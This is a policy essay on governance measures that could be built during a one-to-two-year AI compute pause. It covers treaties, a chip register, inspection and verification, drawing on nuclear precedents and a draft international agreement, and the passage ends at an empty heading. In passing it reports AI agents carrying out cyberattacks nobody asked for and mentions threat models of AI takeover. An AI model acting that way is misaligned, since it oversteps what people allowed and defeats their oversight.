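# Governance measures that could be built during a one-to-two-year compute pause

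## The proposed pause and what it would give time to build

A compute pause is a deliberate, temporary cut in the computing power available for artificial intelligence. The most drastic proposals would switch off 90 to 99 percent of the world's industrial-scale AI computing power for one or two years. Supporters intend this as an emergency measure for when AI systems look dangerous and nobody yet knows how to make them safe.

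A pause would leave the chips and the knowledge of how to use them in place, so its value would depend on what people do before it ends. Governments could use the time to set up an agreement between states and a body to run it, a register of chips, an inspectorate, devices that check what chips are doing, a licensing system, and safety standards backed by tests and audits. States have built comparable institutions before, including for nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, and how quickly they did so is probably the best guide to what could be built in twelve to twenty-four months.

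### Why computing power

"Compute" is shorthand for computing capacity. Training an AI model takes vast numbers of arithmetic operations on data, and every later use of the model takes more. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, treats compute as critical to development, training and deployment. The operations run on AI chips, or accelerators, which are specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the power and cooling to keep them running.

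Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time gives the total compute used in a training run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second will perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations over 100 days of continuous use. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, the type of arithmetic step counted here, and a FLOP threshold is a limit on the total. A law can put duties on runs above the threshold and exempt smaller ones.

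*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four features that set compute apart from the other inputs to AI progress: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw more than 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City, not counting the overheads of the buildings that hold them. Two companies can't hold the same chip at once, so a supplier or a government can keep it from someone. Inspectors can count chips and read their speed off a specification. Chip production runs through several bottlenecks. Algorithms, by contrast, can be copied by anyone who has them. The paper draws an analogy between compute and uranium, which is why nuclear-style accounting for chips is appealing.

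The existing stock of AI compute is highly concentrated by owner and by country, but less so by site. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the compute it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. More than 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction in July 2026. Their combined capacity was equal to about 12 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip that serves as the common unit), which *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts at only about 27 percent of deployed AI compute.

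These figures are estimates with gaps in them, but they suggest that turning off everything the five companies own would fall 19 percentage points short of a 90 percent cut. Turning off every AI chip in the United States and China would fall about eight points short, so third countries would have to take part even at the low end of the range. Closing the 60 largest sites would fall far short. A 90 percent cut would also affect many users who have never trained a large model, because Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is held outside the companies that build the most advanced models.

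### Buterin's pause button

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed the pause in *d/acc* (January 2025). The abbreviation stands for a programme of speeding up technologies that defend people without handing more power to a central authority. Buterin's first choice of regulation was legal liability for users of AI, for the companies that deploy and develop it, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment an AI hijacks. He would want something more "muscular" only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. In that case, he would want a standing capability to reduce the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment.

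In the scheme's advanced form, manufacturers put a small trusted chip into every new piece of industrial-scale AI hardware. Each week, the chip needs new digital signatures (codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce) from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. If any of the three withholds its signature, the hardware stops.

The signatures are the same for every device, so nobody could authorise one machine without authorising all the others. Buterin wants this because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any ordinary safety law to exempt the military of the government that passes it. A switch in the hardware makes such exemptions difficult, and random inspections could confirm that the switch is there.

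The pause would exempt consumer hardware. It would leave 1 to 10 percent of compute available, because cutting further would mean restricting laptops and forcing harsh measures on small countries. Buterin adds that fetching a weekly signature would be enough of a nuisance to create pressure against ever extending the scheme to home computers.

He prefers this to rules that trigger on the size of a training run. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 reached state-of-the-art quality for about $6 million, while newer "reasoning" models shifted spending from training to use. Thresholds in dollars and in FLOP both measure the training run, so both miss capability that comes from elsewhere. A cut in total hardware does not require predicting where capability will come from next.

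If no machine can run unless all do, then safety research and model testing must also stop, except on hardware outside the scheme. *d/acc* does not address this problem. A shutdown by legal order could exempt a few laboratories for that work, but it could also exempt the military, and Buterin is trying to avoid a slide toward such exemptions.

He acknowledges that the pause is a temporary stopgap, since he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. The pause would give time to build defences against the ways an AI might cause catastrophic harm: better computer security, better protection against engineered disease, and better resistance to manipulation. He is very optimistic about how much one or two years could achieve, writing that a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. This figure is rhetorical,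 and it is more plausible for software than for treaties.

*Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2025) reported that Buterin repeated the idea in December 2025 as an alternative to Senator Sanders's demand for a halt to building large AI data centres. Engineers and policymakers would still have to prepare it. Factories install the approval chip as they produce new hardware, so it does not affect the millions of accelerators already in service. A pause that began today would therefore have to rely on the cruder measures that *d/acc* mentions: requiring owners to register their hardware, verifying where it is, and ordering them by law to turn it off. Other tools are also at an early stage. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers still working on the technology that could make a slowdown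 possible.

### What the time would be for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. They could spend it on alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. He says the trouble with proposals to pause was always the question "What would you do with the extra time?", which had no good answer in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone seriously or to act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their dangers to doing human psychology on bacteria. He now thinks the answer is clear, because current models offer plenty of material for alignment research. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up the building of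 its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. He adds that society needs time to deliberate about how it wants to use the technology.

Other proposals would use the time differently. In March 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop new data centres in the United States until the country has safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). The bill would leave existing chips running, so it would freeze growth rather than pause compute. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a version in which one company stops its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller capability experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and product work. The company would resume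 training if its example did not lead others to pause.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judge that a slowdown of about a year would most likely be too short to prevent a takeover by AI. They conclude that the year should go into establishing a more durable policy regime. There is a good case for putting this ahead of the other uses of the pause, or at least for pursuing it alongside them. Even if researchers use the pause to find a better way to train safe models, a careless developer can ignore it when the chips come back on unless a rule requires its use and someone can check compliance.

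Larsen and Dean are writing about pacing, which people on both sides of the argument confuse with pausing. A pause stops an activity for a period, while pacing lets it continue at a controlled rate. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability arrive within a jurisdiction. In Amodei's version, companies keep training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators embedded in the companies confirm this. Larsen and Dean's version keeps nearly all the chips in use but changes what they are used for. In their worked example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. Buterin's button would take the chips away from both research and customers.

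Amodei wants to pace AI development but rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that AI's benefits are great. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. A compute pause would largely shut down his company's business, though that doesn't make his reasons wrong.

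These objections do not apply equally to Buterin's proposal. The fear of losing to authoritarian states is an argument against a pause that only democracies observe. A pause that binds every country on the same terms raises a different problem, which is whether the United States and China could each verify that the other's chips were off. The objection about lost benefits applies in full to a 90 percent cut, which would take most AI services away from their users. Whether developers can build AI safely is roughly what a pause would give them time to find out.

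There is also disagreement about who should pause. Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) criticizes a plan that he attributes to the writer Scott Alexander, under which the safety-minded companies race ahead, pause among themselves at the last moment, and release an aligned system just before their rivals catch up. Buterin thinks that in practice this means a small group seizing the lead because it trusts itself. The plan is also poorly suited to building institutions, because a truce between a few companies that lasts only as long as their lead creates no inspectorate or law.

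### Measures for the first day and measures for afterwards

Some of the institutions have to work before a pause can begin, while others are not needed until it ends. Three terms come up throughout. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreed rule. Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator has approved it. A safety standard is a written requirement precise enough for an assessor to say whether a developer meets it. Licensing and standards depend on each other, because a regulator needs standards to decide what to license, and standards are only advisory unless they are backed by a licence requirement or some other sanction.

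| Measure | What the first day of a pause requires | What the end of the pause requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and governing body | Someone with the authority to order the cut and settle disputes | Rules, a budget and a membership that outlast the emergency |
| Register of chips | A list of the main owners and sites | A complete list, including small owners and new chips |
| Inspectorate | Visits to confirm that known sites are off | Routine visits, and a way to look for undeclared sites |
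| Verification devices | Simple checks that chips are idle | Evidence of what running chips are doing |
| Licensing | Nothing, as the general ban covers it | Decisions on who may train and release which models |
| Standards, tests and audits | Nothing | An agreed account of what a developer must show |

Inspection gets harder when the pause ends. During a deep cut in compute use, an inspector mostly has to confirm that a data centre is idle, and one that draws almost no power is not training anything large. Afterwards, the same data centre can lawfully run at full load, and the inspector has to tell permitted work from forbidden work. An inspectorate that did well during the pause might be unready for that task.

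The list of things to check also grows. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Unless the pause also halts deliveries, a register that is accurate at the start of the pause will be badly out of date by the end.

### Four dates

The time earlier institutions took to move between four points is a better guide to what fits into one or two years than their founding dates. The first point is the political decision, when the people with the power to act settled that they would. The second is the legal mandate, when the new body gained its authority, for instance because a statute passed or a treaty entered into force (began to bind its parties). The third is first operation, when the first real inspection, licence or test takes place. The fourth is full coverage, when the measure reaches everything it is supposed to reach.

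An institution can exist on paper for years before it works, because many of the steps in setting it up depend on earlier ones. Legislatures have to ratify the agreement that diplomats signed. The body can't hire until it has a budget. Its inspectors can't visit sites until owners have declared them and agreed terms of access, and they can't check much until someone has written the procedures and supplied the instruments. Some of this work can run in parallel, and a government in a hurry can start some of it before the law is in place. Even so, the founding of an institution is very weak evidence that it works, and a first inspection is only somewhat better evidence.

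Measures that enforce a pause must start operating on its first day, while those that govern what follows must reach full coverage before the chips restart.

Buterin's approval chip shows how far apart the last two dates can be. Suppose every new accelerator had the chip from a certain day, older accelerators stayed in service, and the world's AI compute kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. After 12 months, two thirds of all compute would have the chip. Reaching 90 percent would take about 25 months, and reaching 99 percent would take more than four years. This would be in addition to the time needed to design the chip, pass the law and prepare the factories. Coverage would take longer if compute grew more slowly, or if a pause began in the meantime and buyers stopped ordering hardware they were not allowed to run.

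## The agreement between states and the body that runs it

Some body must have the authority to order cuts in compute, rule on complaints of cheating and decide when the chips come back on. States normally create such a body by treaty. Signing the treaty commits a government to very little, and the treaty enters into force only when enough governments have ratified it. Before then, a preparatory commission, which is a temporary committee of the signatories, draws up a budget, arranges a headquarters in a host country and recruits the first staff.

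Negotiations alone can take longer than a one-to-two-year pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1991. The treaty entered into force three years later.

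### Two slow cases and a fast one

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. An international conference approved its statute in October 1956, and the statute entered into force in July 1957, nearly 44 months after the speech. Governments spent most of that time agreeing on the text. The statute then took nine months to enter into force, because it required only 18 ratifications, at least three of them from a list of five leading nuclear states. A preparatory commission started work as soon as the statute opened for signature, and it could borrow money from the UN. The new agency set up its offices in a former hotel in Vienna.

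Inspections took much longer. The agency adopted its first rules for safeguards, the accounting and inspection used to check whether nuclear material is going into weapons, in 1961. Its inspectors made their first visits in the early 1960s, about eight years after Eisenhower's speech. They could go only where a government had asked for safeguards or a supplier of nuclear equipment had insisted on them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, obliged member states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA's board approved a standard safeguards agreement in 1971, and each state then had to conclude its own version. The NPT gave its founding members 18 months from the start of negotiations to do this, but the agreements with Japan and with the European Community's non-nuclear-weapon states took effect only in 1977.

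The delay had more to do with politics than engineering. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, describes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* how national, regional and international actors competed to write the rules. She argues that Eisenhower wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but also to legitimise nuclear technology and draw public attention away from its military side. Because the IAEA had several purposes, it could start work without a strong inspectorate, and for its first 13 years it had no general obligation to enforce.

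The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had the opposite problem. States began to sign the treaty in September 1996, and two months later they set up a preparatory commission to build a worldwide network of sensors. Its secretariat started work in Vienna in March 1997 and certified the first monitoring stations in 2000. The planned network of 337 facilities is now about 90 percent complete and has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Yet after 30 years the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and India, have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. Until all nine ratify, the organisation can't send inspectors to the site of an explosion.

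Judging by these two bodies, an entry-into-force clause can determine whether a treaty ever takes effect. If a compute treaty required ratification by every state with a large data centre before it took effect, any one of them could block it. It could instead take effect once the United States and China had ratified it, and other states could join when they were ready.

Iran and six powers agreed on an interim nuclear deal in Geneva on 24 November 2013, and it took effect 57 days later, on 20 January 2014. Iran promised to stop its most sensitive uranium enrichment in return for limited relief from sanctions. The IAEA confirmed that Iran had begun to comply on the day the deal took effect. The agency's board endorsed the new monitoring work four days after it had started.

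This was possible because the deal was a short political commitment that no legislature had to ratify. It ran for six months at a time, and either side could reverse its steps. The IAEA also had inspectors and cameras in Iran already. The 57 days therefore show how quickly governments can give an existing inspectorate a new task, but are little evidence of how quickly anyone could build one. They also exclude the months of secret talks between American and Iranian officials before Geneva.

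| Body or deal | Political decision | Legal mandate | First operation | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | December 1953 | July 1957 (nearly 44 months) | Early 1960s (about 8 years) | Standard agreement in 1971, in force in the main industrial states by 1977 (about 24 years) |
| Test-ban organisation | September 1996 | Preparatory mandate in November 1996 (2 months); treaty still not in force | Secretariat in March 1997 (6 months); first certified stations in 2000 (about 4 years) | Not reached after 30 years |
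| Interim deal with Iran | November 2013 | No treaty; IAEA board endorsement in January 2014 (2 months) | January 2014 (57 days) | Within weeks, at the sites the deal listed |

Negotiators meant the interim deal to last six months while they worked out a permanent agreement. They didn't finish the text until July 2015, and the permanent agreement took effect in January 2016, so the interim deal ran for two years. If negotiators began a lasting compute agreement on the first day of a pause and worked at the same pace, a 12-month pause would end before they finished the text, and a 24-month pause would end just as the agreement took effect.

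### Which steps governments can shorten

Ratification is the easiest step to speed up. An American treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, but a president can conclude an executive agreement alone, or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Congress approved it by joint resolution, and it was in force by October. A US statute could be an obstacle for a president who tried to act without Congress, because it requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any militarily significant limit on the armed forces or their weapons. Buterin's version of the pause is meant to cover military computers, so opponents would probably raise this immediately.

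A president can make an executive agreement quickly, but the next president can undo it. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that the permanent Iran agreement took effect in 2016 and that the United States left it in 2018, after a change of president. American participation lasted about 28 months. That is longer than a compute pause, so an executive agreement might be durable enough for the pause itself, but it would be a weak basis for whatever is meant to follow.

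Provisional application lets states carry out a treaty before it has formally entered into force. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments negotiated a convention that obliges a state to give early warning of a nuclear accident with effects beyond its borders, and opened it for signature that September. Any state could declare that it would apply the convention at once, and only three states had to join for it to enter into force, which it did in October. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed much of world trade from 1948, operated under a protocol of provisional application for the nearly half a century it existed. The disadvantage is that a state can usually end provisional application by giving notice that it doesn't intend to join the treaty.

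A UN Security Council resolution could bind countries that took no part in the negotiations, because the Council's binding decisions apply to every UN member without ratification. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 only 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It ordered all states to freeze terrorists' funds and created a committee to monitor compliance. A similar resolution would be valuable for a compute pause, because the United States and China could not reach a 90 percent cut on their own. But they share the veto with Russia, France and Britain, any of which could block the resolution or ask for something in return for supporting it.

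None of these devices provides staff, and they do not automatically bind companies. Scher and colleagues note that the United States, which had ratified the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, needed a separate act of Congress in 1998 to apply it to its own industry. A government that wants to switch off privately owned data centres would likewise need a domestic law that lets it, unless existing emergency powers are enough. Legislators can write that law while diplomats are still negotiating.

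Governments could save more time by housing the new body inside an existing agency, which would already have a headquarters, a payroll and agreements on the legal immunity of its staff. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, suggest that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could take on AI work, since it already combines standards with regulations that states revise at regular conferences. Those conferences are held only every three or four years, so the agency's offices and contracts would be more useful during a pause than its procedures. Member governments could lend specialists for the first months, much as they lend officers to peacekeeping missions, and the body could recruit permanent staff later.

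### What the draft agreement would set up

Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their November 2025 draft would delay superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The draft would let data centres keep running existing models under supervision. It is therefore closer to a regime that might follow a compute pause than to the pause itself.

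It sorts training runs by size:

- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, apart from exceptions that the agreement's technical body may allow for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present at the site. They may use only techniques from an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
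- Further training of models that predate the agreement has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the 10²² FLOP threshold in about a week and the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in two years. A training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which ten thousand faster chips could complete in 100 days, would use 90 times the limit. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025, so the limit is below what leading developers were using at that time.

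Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so their draft limits the FLOP used in training instead. Such a limit becomes less effective over time. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued through a two-year pause, a run at the limit would achieve what had taken nine times as much compute at the beginning. The draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient and lets officials lower the limits.

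Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council starts with the United States and China as its only members and can admit others. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General and approves inspections of suspected sites. It acts only by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, which sits under the Council, collects declarations, coordinates monitoring, keeps the list of approved techniques and tests models. The Director-General leads it for a four-year term, renewable once, but the Council can dismiss him or her at any time. Council members pay all the costs.

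In an emergency, the Director-General can change the training limits immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either member can block approval. Almost no other arms control limits can be changed this quickly, because changing a number can mean renegotiating a treaty. The deadlines for complaints are also short. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, compared with ten days to reply under the chemical weapons treaty.

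Under the consensus rule, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site requires the agreement of both Council members, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A formal finding that either had broken the agreement would also need the vote of the accused. Scher and colleagues compare their Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and no vetoes, so it can act over a member's objections. In February 2006, it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

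The draft compensates for this outside the Council. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the American and the Chinese government, and each also runs its own verification through its intelligence services. A state with credible evidence of a dangerous project may then act alone, at first through sanctions and, as a last resort, through sabotage or military strikes on data centres. So the real check on the two most powerful members is what each might do to the other. That may be the most any agreement between them can offer, but relying on it during a crisis is frightening. A two-member council could also deadlock in the first week of a pause.

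Some of the draft's time limits also fit a short pause better than others. Withdrawal requires 12 months' notice, so a state that gave notice on the first day would remain bound throughout a one-year pause. During the notice period, it would have to hand over or permanently disable all its larger groups of chips. Scher and colleagues could not readily find a precedent for this condition. But the first conference to review how the agreement is working would come after three years, after even a two-year pause had ended.

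Much of this system would not need a new international organisation. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out their nuclear treaties themselves, by exchanging data, inspecting each other's bases and taking disputes to joint commissions. Scher and colleagues cite those treaties as precedents for leaving verification to the parties. A secretariat of perhaps a few dozen officials, half from each country, could do the equivalent for chips.

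| Task in the draft | What would be enough to run it |
|---|---|
| Ordering the cut and discussing disputes | A joint American and Chinese commission |
| Exchanging declarations and visiting each other's sites | The two-state secretariat and national inspectors |
| Approving training runs in the United States and China | The same inspectors, with technical support |
| Following new chips through factories and buyers in other countries | A wider organisation, or separate agreements with the main producing countries |
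| Inspecting data centres in third countries | A wider organisation that those countries accept |
| Maintaining the list of techniques and testing models | A permanent expert staff |

A pause needs the tasks in the upper half of the table at its start, so the two governments could begin with a secretariat and build the rest of the organisation later. But they would have to bring in other countries early. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the agency. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for chips. China would have to consent to the wording, which might take longer to settle than the inspections themselves.

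### How good a model is the IAEA?

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" became common in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman named the agency as a precedent before the US Senate. The analogy has some appeal because the IAEA sets standards, carries out inspections, protects the commercial secrets it learns and coordinates information in emergencies, all of which an AI body would have to do.

Afina and Lewis, writing for the British think tank Chatham House, object that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI because it is nothing like nuclear material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can find in tiny amounts. AI is mainly software with countless uses, and anyone can copy an open model.

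This argument holds for models but is much weaker for chips, which an agency could count much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. A compute pause requires such a count. Nuclear inspectors still have one large advantage, because a cloth wiped over a surface can reveal enrichment that took place years ago, while a chip that ran a forbidden job last month looks the same as one that didn't. Counting chips would show that a declared stock is still there, but the agency would need other methods to learn what the chips had been doing.

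Afina and Lewis also wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI", and they thought talk of catastrophe was distracting people from harms already under way. AI agents have since carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, which is evidence of a loss of control, though not of a threat to human survival. Governments that had agreed to switch off 90 percent of the world's AI compute would already have decided that the risk was serious enough to act on, so the objection bears more on whether a pause will happen than on what to build during one.

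They would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration for approving products and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for assembling evidence. Both could be useful after a pause, but neither offers a way for two rival governments to check that each other's machines are off.

Röhrlich is sceptical of the analogy, but also of some popular arguments against it, such as the claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI doesn't. She replies that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay, and that states drew it through years of negotiation. Building the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the war, so the shock of Hiroshima wasn't enough on its own to make leaders stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In her account, states adopted the instruments they could agree on, which weren't the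 most foolproof ones available. The IAEA's history is therefore evidence against the claim that the world can respond quickly to a dangerous technology.

Wasil's criticism concerns enforcement. The IAEA can inspect and report, but it cannot punish violations and must refer them to its member states and the Security Council. This worked for a time with Iran. Whistleblowers exposed a secret programme, the agency confirmed violations, sanctions followed, and Iran eventually accepted limits and extensive inspections. The system weakened when the United States withdrew from the agreement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found Syria in violation in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked stronger penalties.

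Wasil still sees some use in such bodies. Their inspectors give governments facts that they could not easily get from a rival, and an agreement on AI would need to hold only long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced systems safely. An agreement to pause for one or two years would need to hold for even less time. Great powers could probably stay interested in a bargain for that long, especially if each thought the other was close to something dangerous.

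The IAEA is also limited as a model because its main job under the NPT is to check states that do not have nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian facilities that they choose to offer. An AI agency built the same way would watch everyone except the two countries with the most chips. The treaties under which Americans and Russians inspected each other are better precedents for the United States and China. The IAEA's methods suit the remaining countries, whose chips matter less at the start of a pause and more as time goes on. The draft agreement combines the two approaches, which I think is sounder than using either alone.

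### What exists in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and others. World leaders had called for both in September 2024, so it took 11 months to give them a legal mandate. The panel resembles the climate-style body that Afina and Lewis wanted. Neither body can bind a state or inspect a data centre, and their remit excludes military AI. They could provide scientific advice and a forum during a pause, but they have no authority to run the pause.

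China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round in November, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

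The September agreement left nearly all the details open. Chinese officials told 玉渊谭天 that time had been very short and that the November round would take up specific problems. The article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what these could be: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how soon, and what happens if it does not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November meeting in Shenzhen to produce shared testing methods and a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

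Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not explain what these are. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met separately. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. The summit reports do not describe a working channel, shared tests or rules for reporting incidents. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

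The two governments also disagree about the wider framework. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, though China would keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The journalist who had asked about this, quoted in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), suggested that the incident channel reflected the narrower American focus on safety and early warning. In November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, and China responded by criticising closed and exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). A Security Council resolution following a deal between the two might satisfy both, since it would give an American-style bargain a UN mandate.

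Competition over chips also threatens the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said on his return that American companies must keep their lead. A register or an inspection would require each side to reveal how much computing power it has to the rival trying to overtake it.

Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their agreement, and the events of 2026 correspond to parts of the first two stages. Stage one includes a joint declaration by the two heads of state on responsible AI development. Stage two includes secure communication channels between senior officials, which the two governments have agreed on in principle. In stage two, each government would also tell the other in confidence, once a year, what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they run on,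 and the location and capacity of its data centres.

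## A register of AI chips and data centres

The yearly exchange in the second stage of that path would give each government a rough list of the other's data centres. A register of chips adds enough detail for someone else to check the list. Each entry gives the data centre's owner and address, the type and number of its chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Nobody can confirm that 90 percent of the world's chips are off without knowing how many there are, so most of the other measures depend on the register.

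The world's stock of AI chips is probably equivalent to about 44 million H100s, based on Liang's estimate that capacity equal to 12 million H100s is 27 percent of the total. One percent of the stock is equivalent to 440,000 H100s, and anyone who could gather that many would finish a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days. A register that covers 99 percent of the world's chips could therefore still miss enough for a run of that size.

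### How officials would compile it

A government starts by ordering everyone who owns more than a set number of AI chips to declare them. The five largest owners already need inventories for their accountants and repair staff, so they could probably file within weeks. Management software can usually read a chip's serial number only while the machine has power, which is a reason to demand serial numbers before ordering the shutdown. Universities, start-ups and small cloud firms will take longer, because someone has to tell them that the rule applies to them.

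Officials also need evidence that doesn't come from the owners. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from the firms that build the chips into servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. There are few of these companies, so a government with legal power over them could have most of the records in weeks. Some large companies design chips for their own data centres and never sell them, so officials would have to get records of those chips from the factories that make them. Customs files show which country a shipment entered. Electricity readings show roughly how much computing a site could support. An H100 draws 700 watts, so ten thousand of them need 7 megawatts before cooling.

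Then comes reconciliation, the work of matching these sources against each other. For a whole country, the sum that should balance is:

chips now held = chips held at the start + chips made + imports − exports − chips destroyed

A mismatch between the seller's and buyer's reports could point to a hidden data centre, but it is usually a mistake. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the sending and receiving countries must each notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) of every transfer of the most dangerous chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Consolidated Unclassified Verification Implementation Report* (2003), both notices arrived for only about two thirds of transfers. About 15 percent of those pairs had discrepancies, such as different dates or different names for the same chemical. Fewer than 60 in every 100 transfers therefore matched cleanly, in a trade that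 consisted mostly of very small quantities. Serial numbers would make chips easier to match, but there are millions of chips, and many have passed through resellers.

A register starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, because owners sell chips, send them for repair and scrap them. A repair can replace a chip with one that has a new serial number, and an owner who wants to hide a working chip can report it as broken. The register therefore needs a rule for each of these events, and staff to record them for as long as it exists.

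Governments can collect declarations from large owners and records from manufacturers within weeks if they already have the legal power to demand them. Tracing resold chips, finding small owners and explaining the gaps would probably take a year or more. Hiring more people can't speed this up much, because governments will often be waiting for a foreign company or another government to answer.

### The draft agreement's rules

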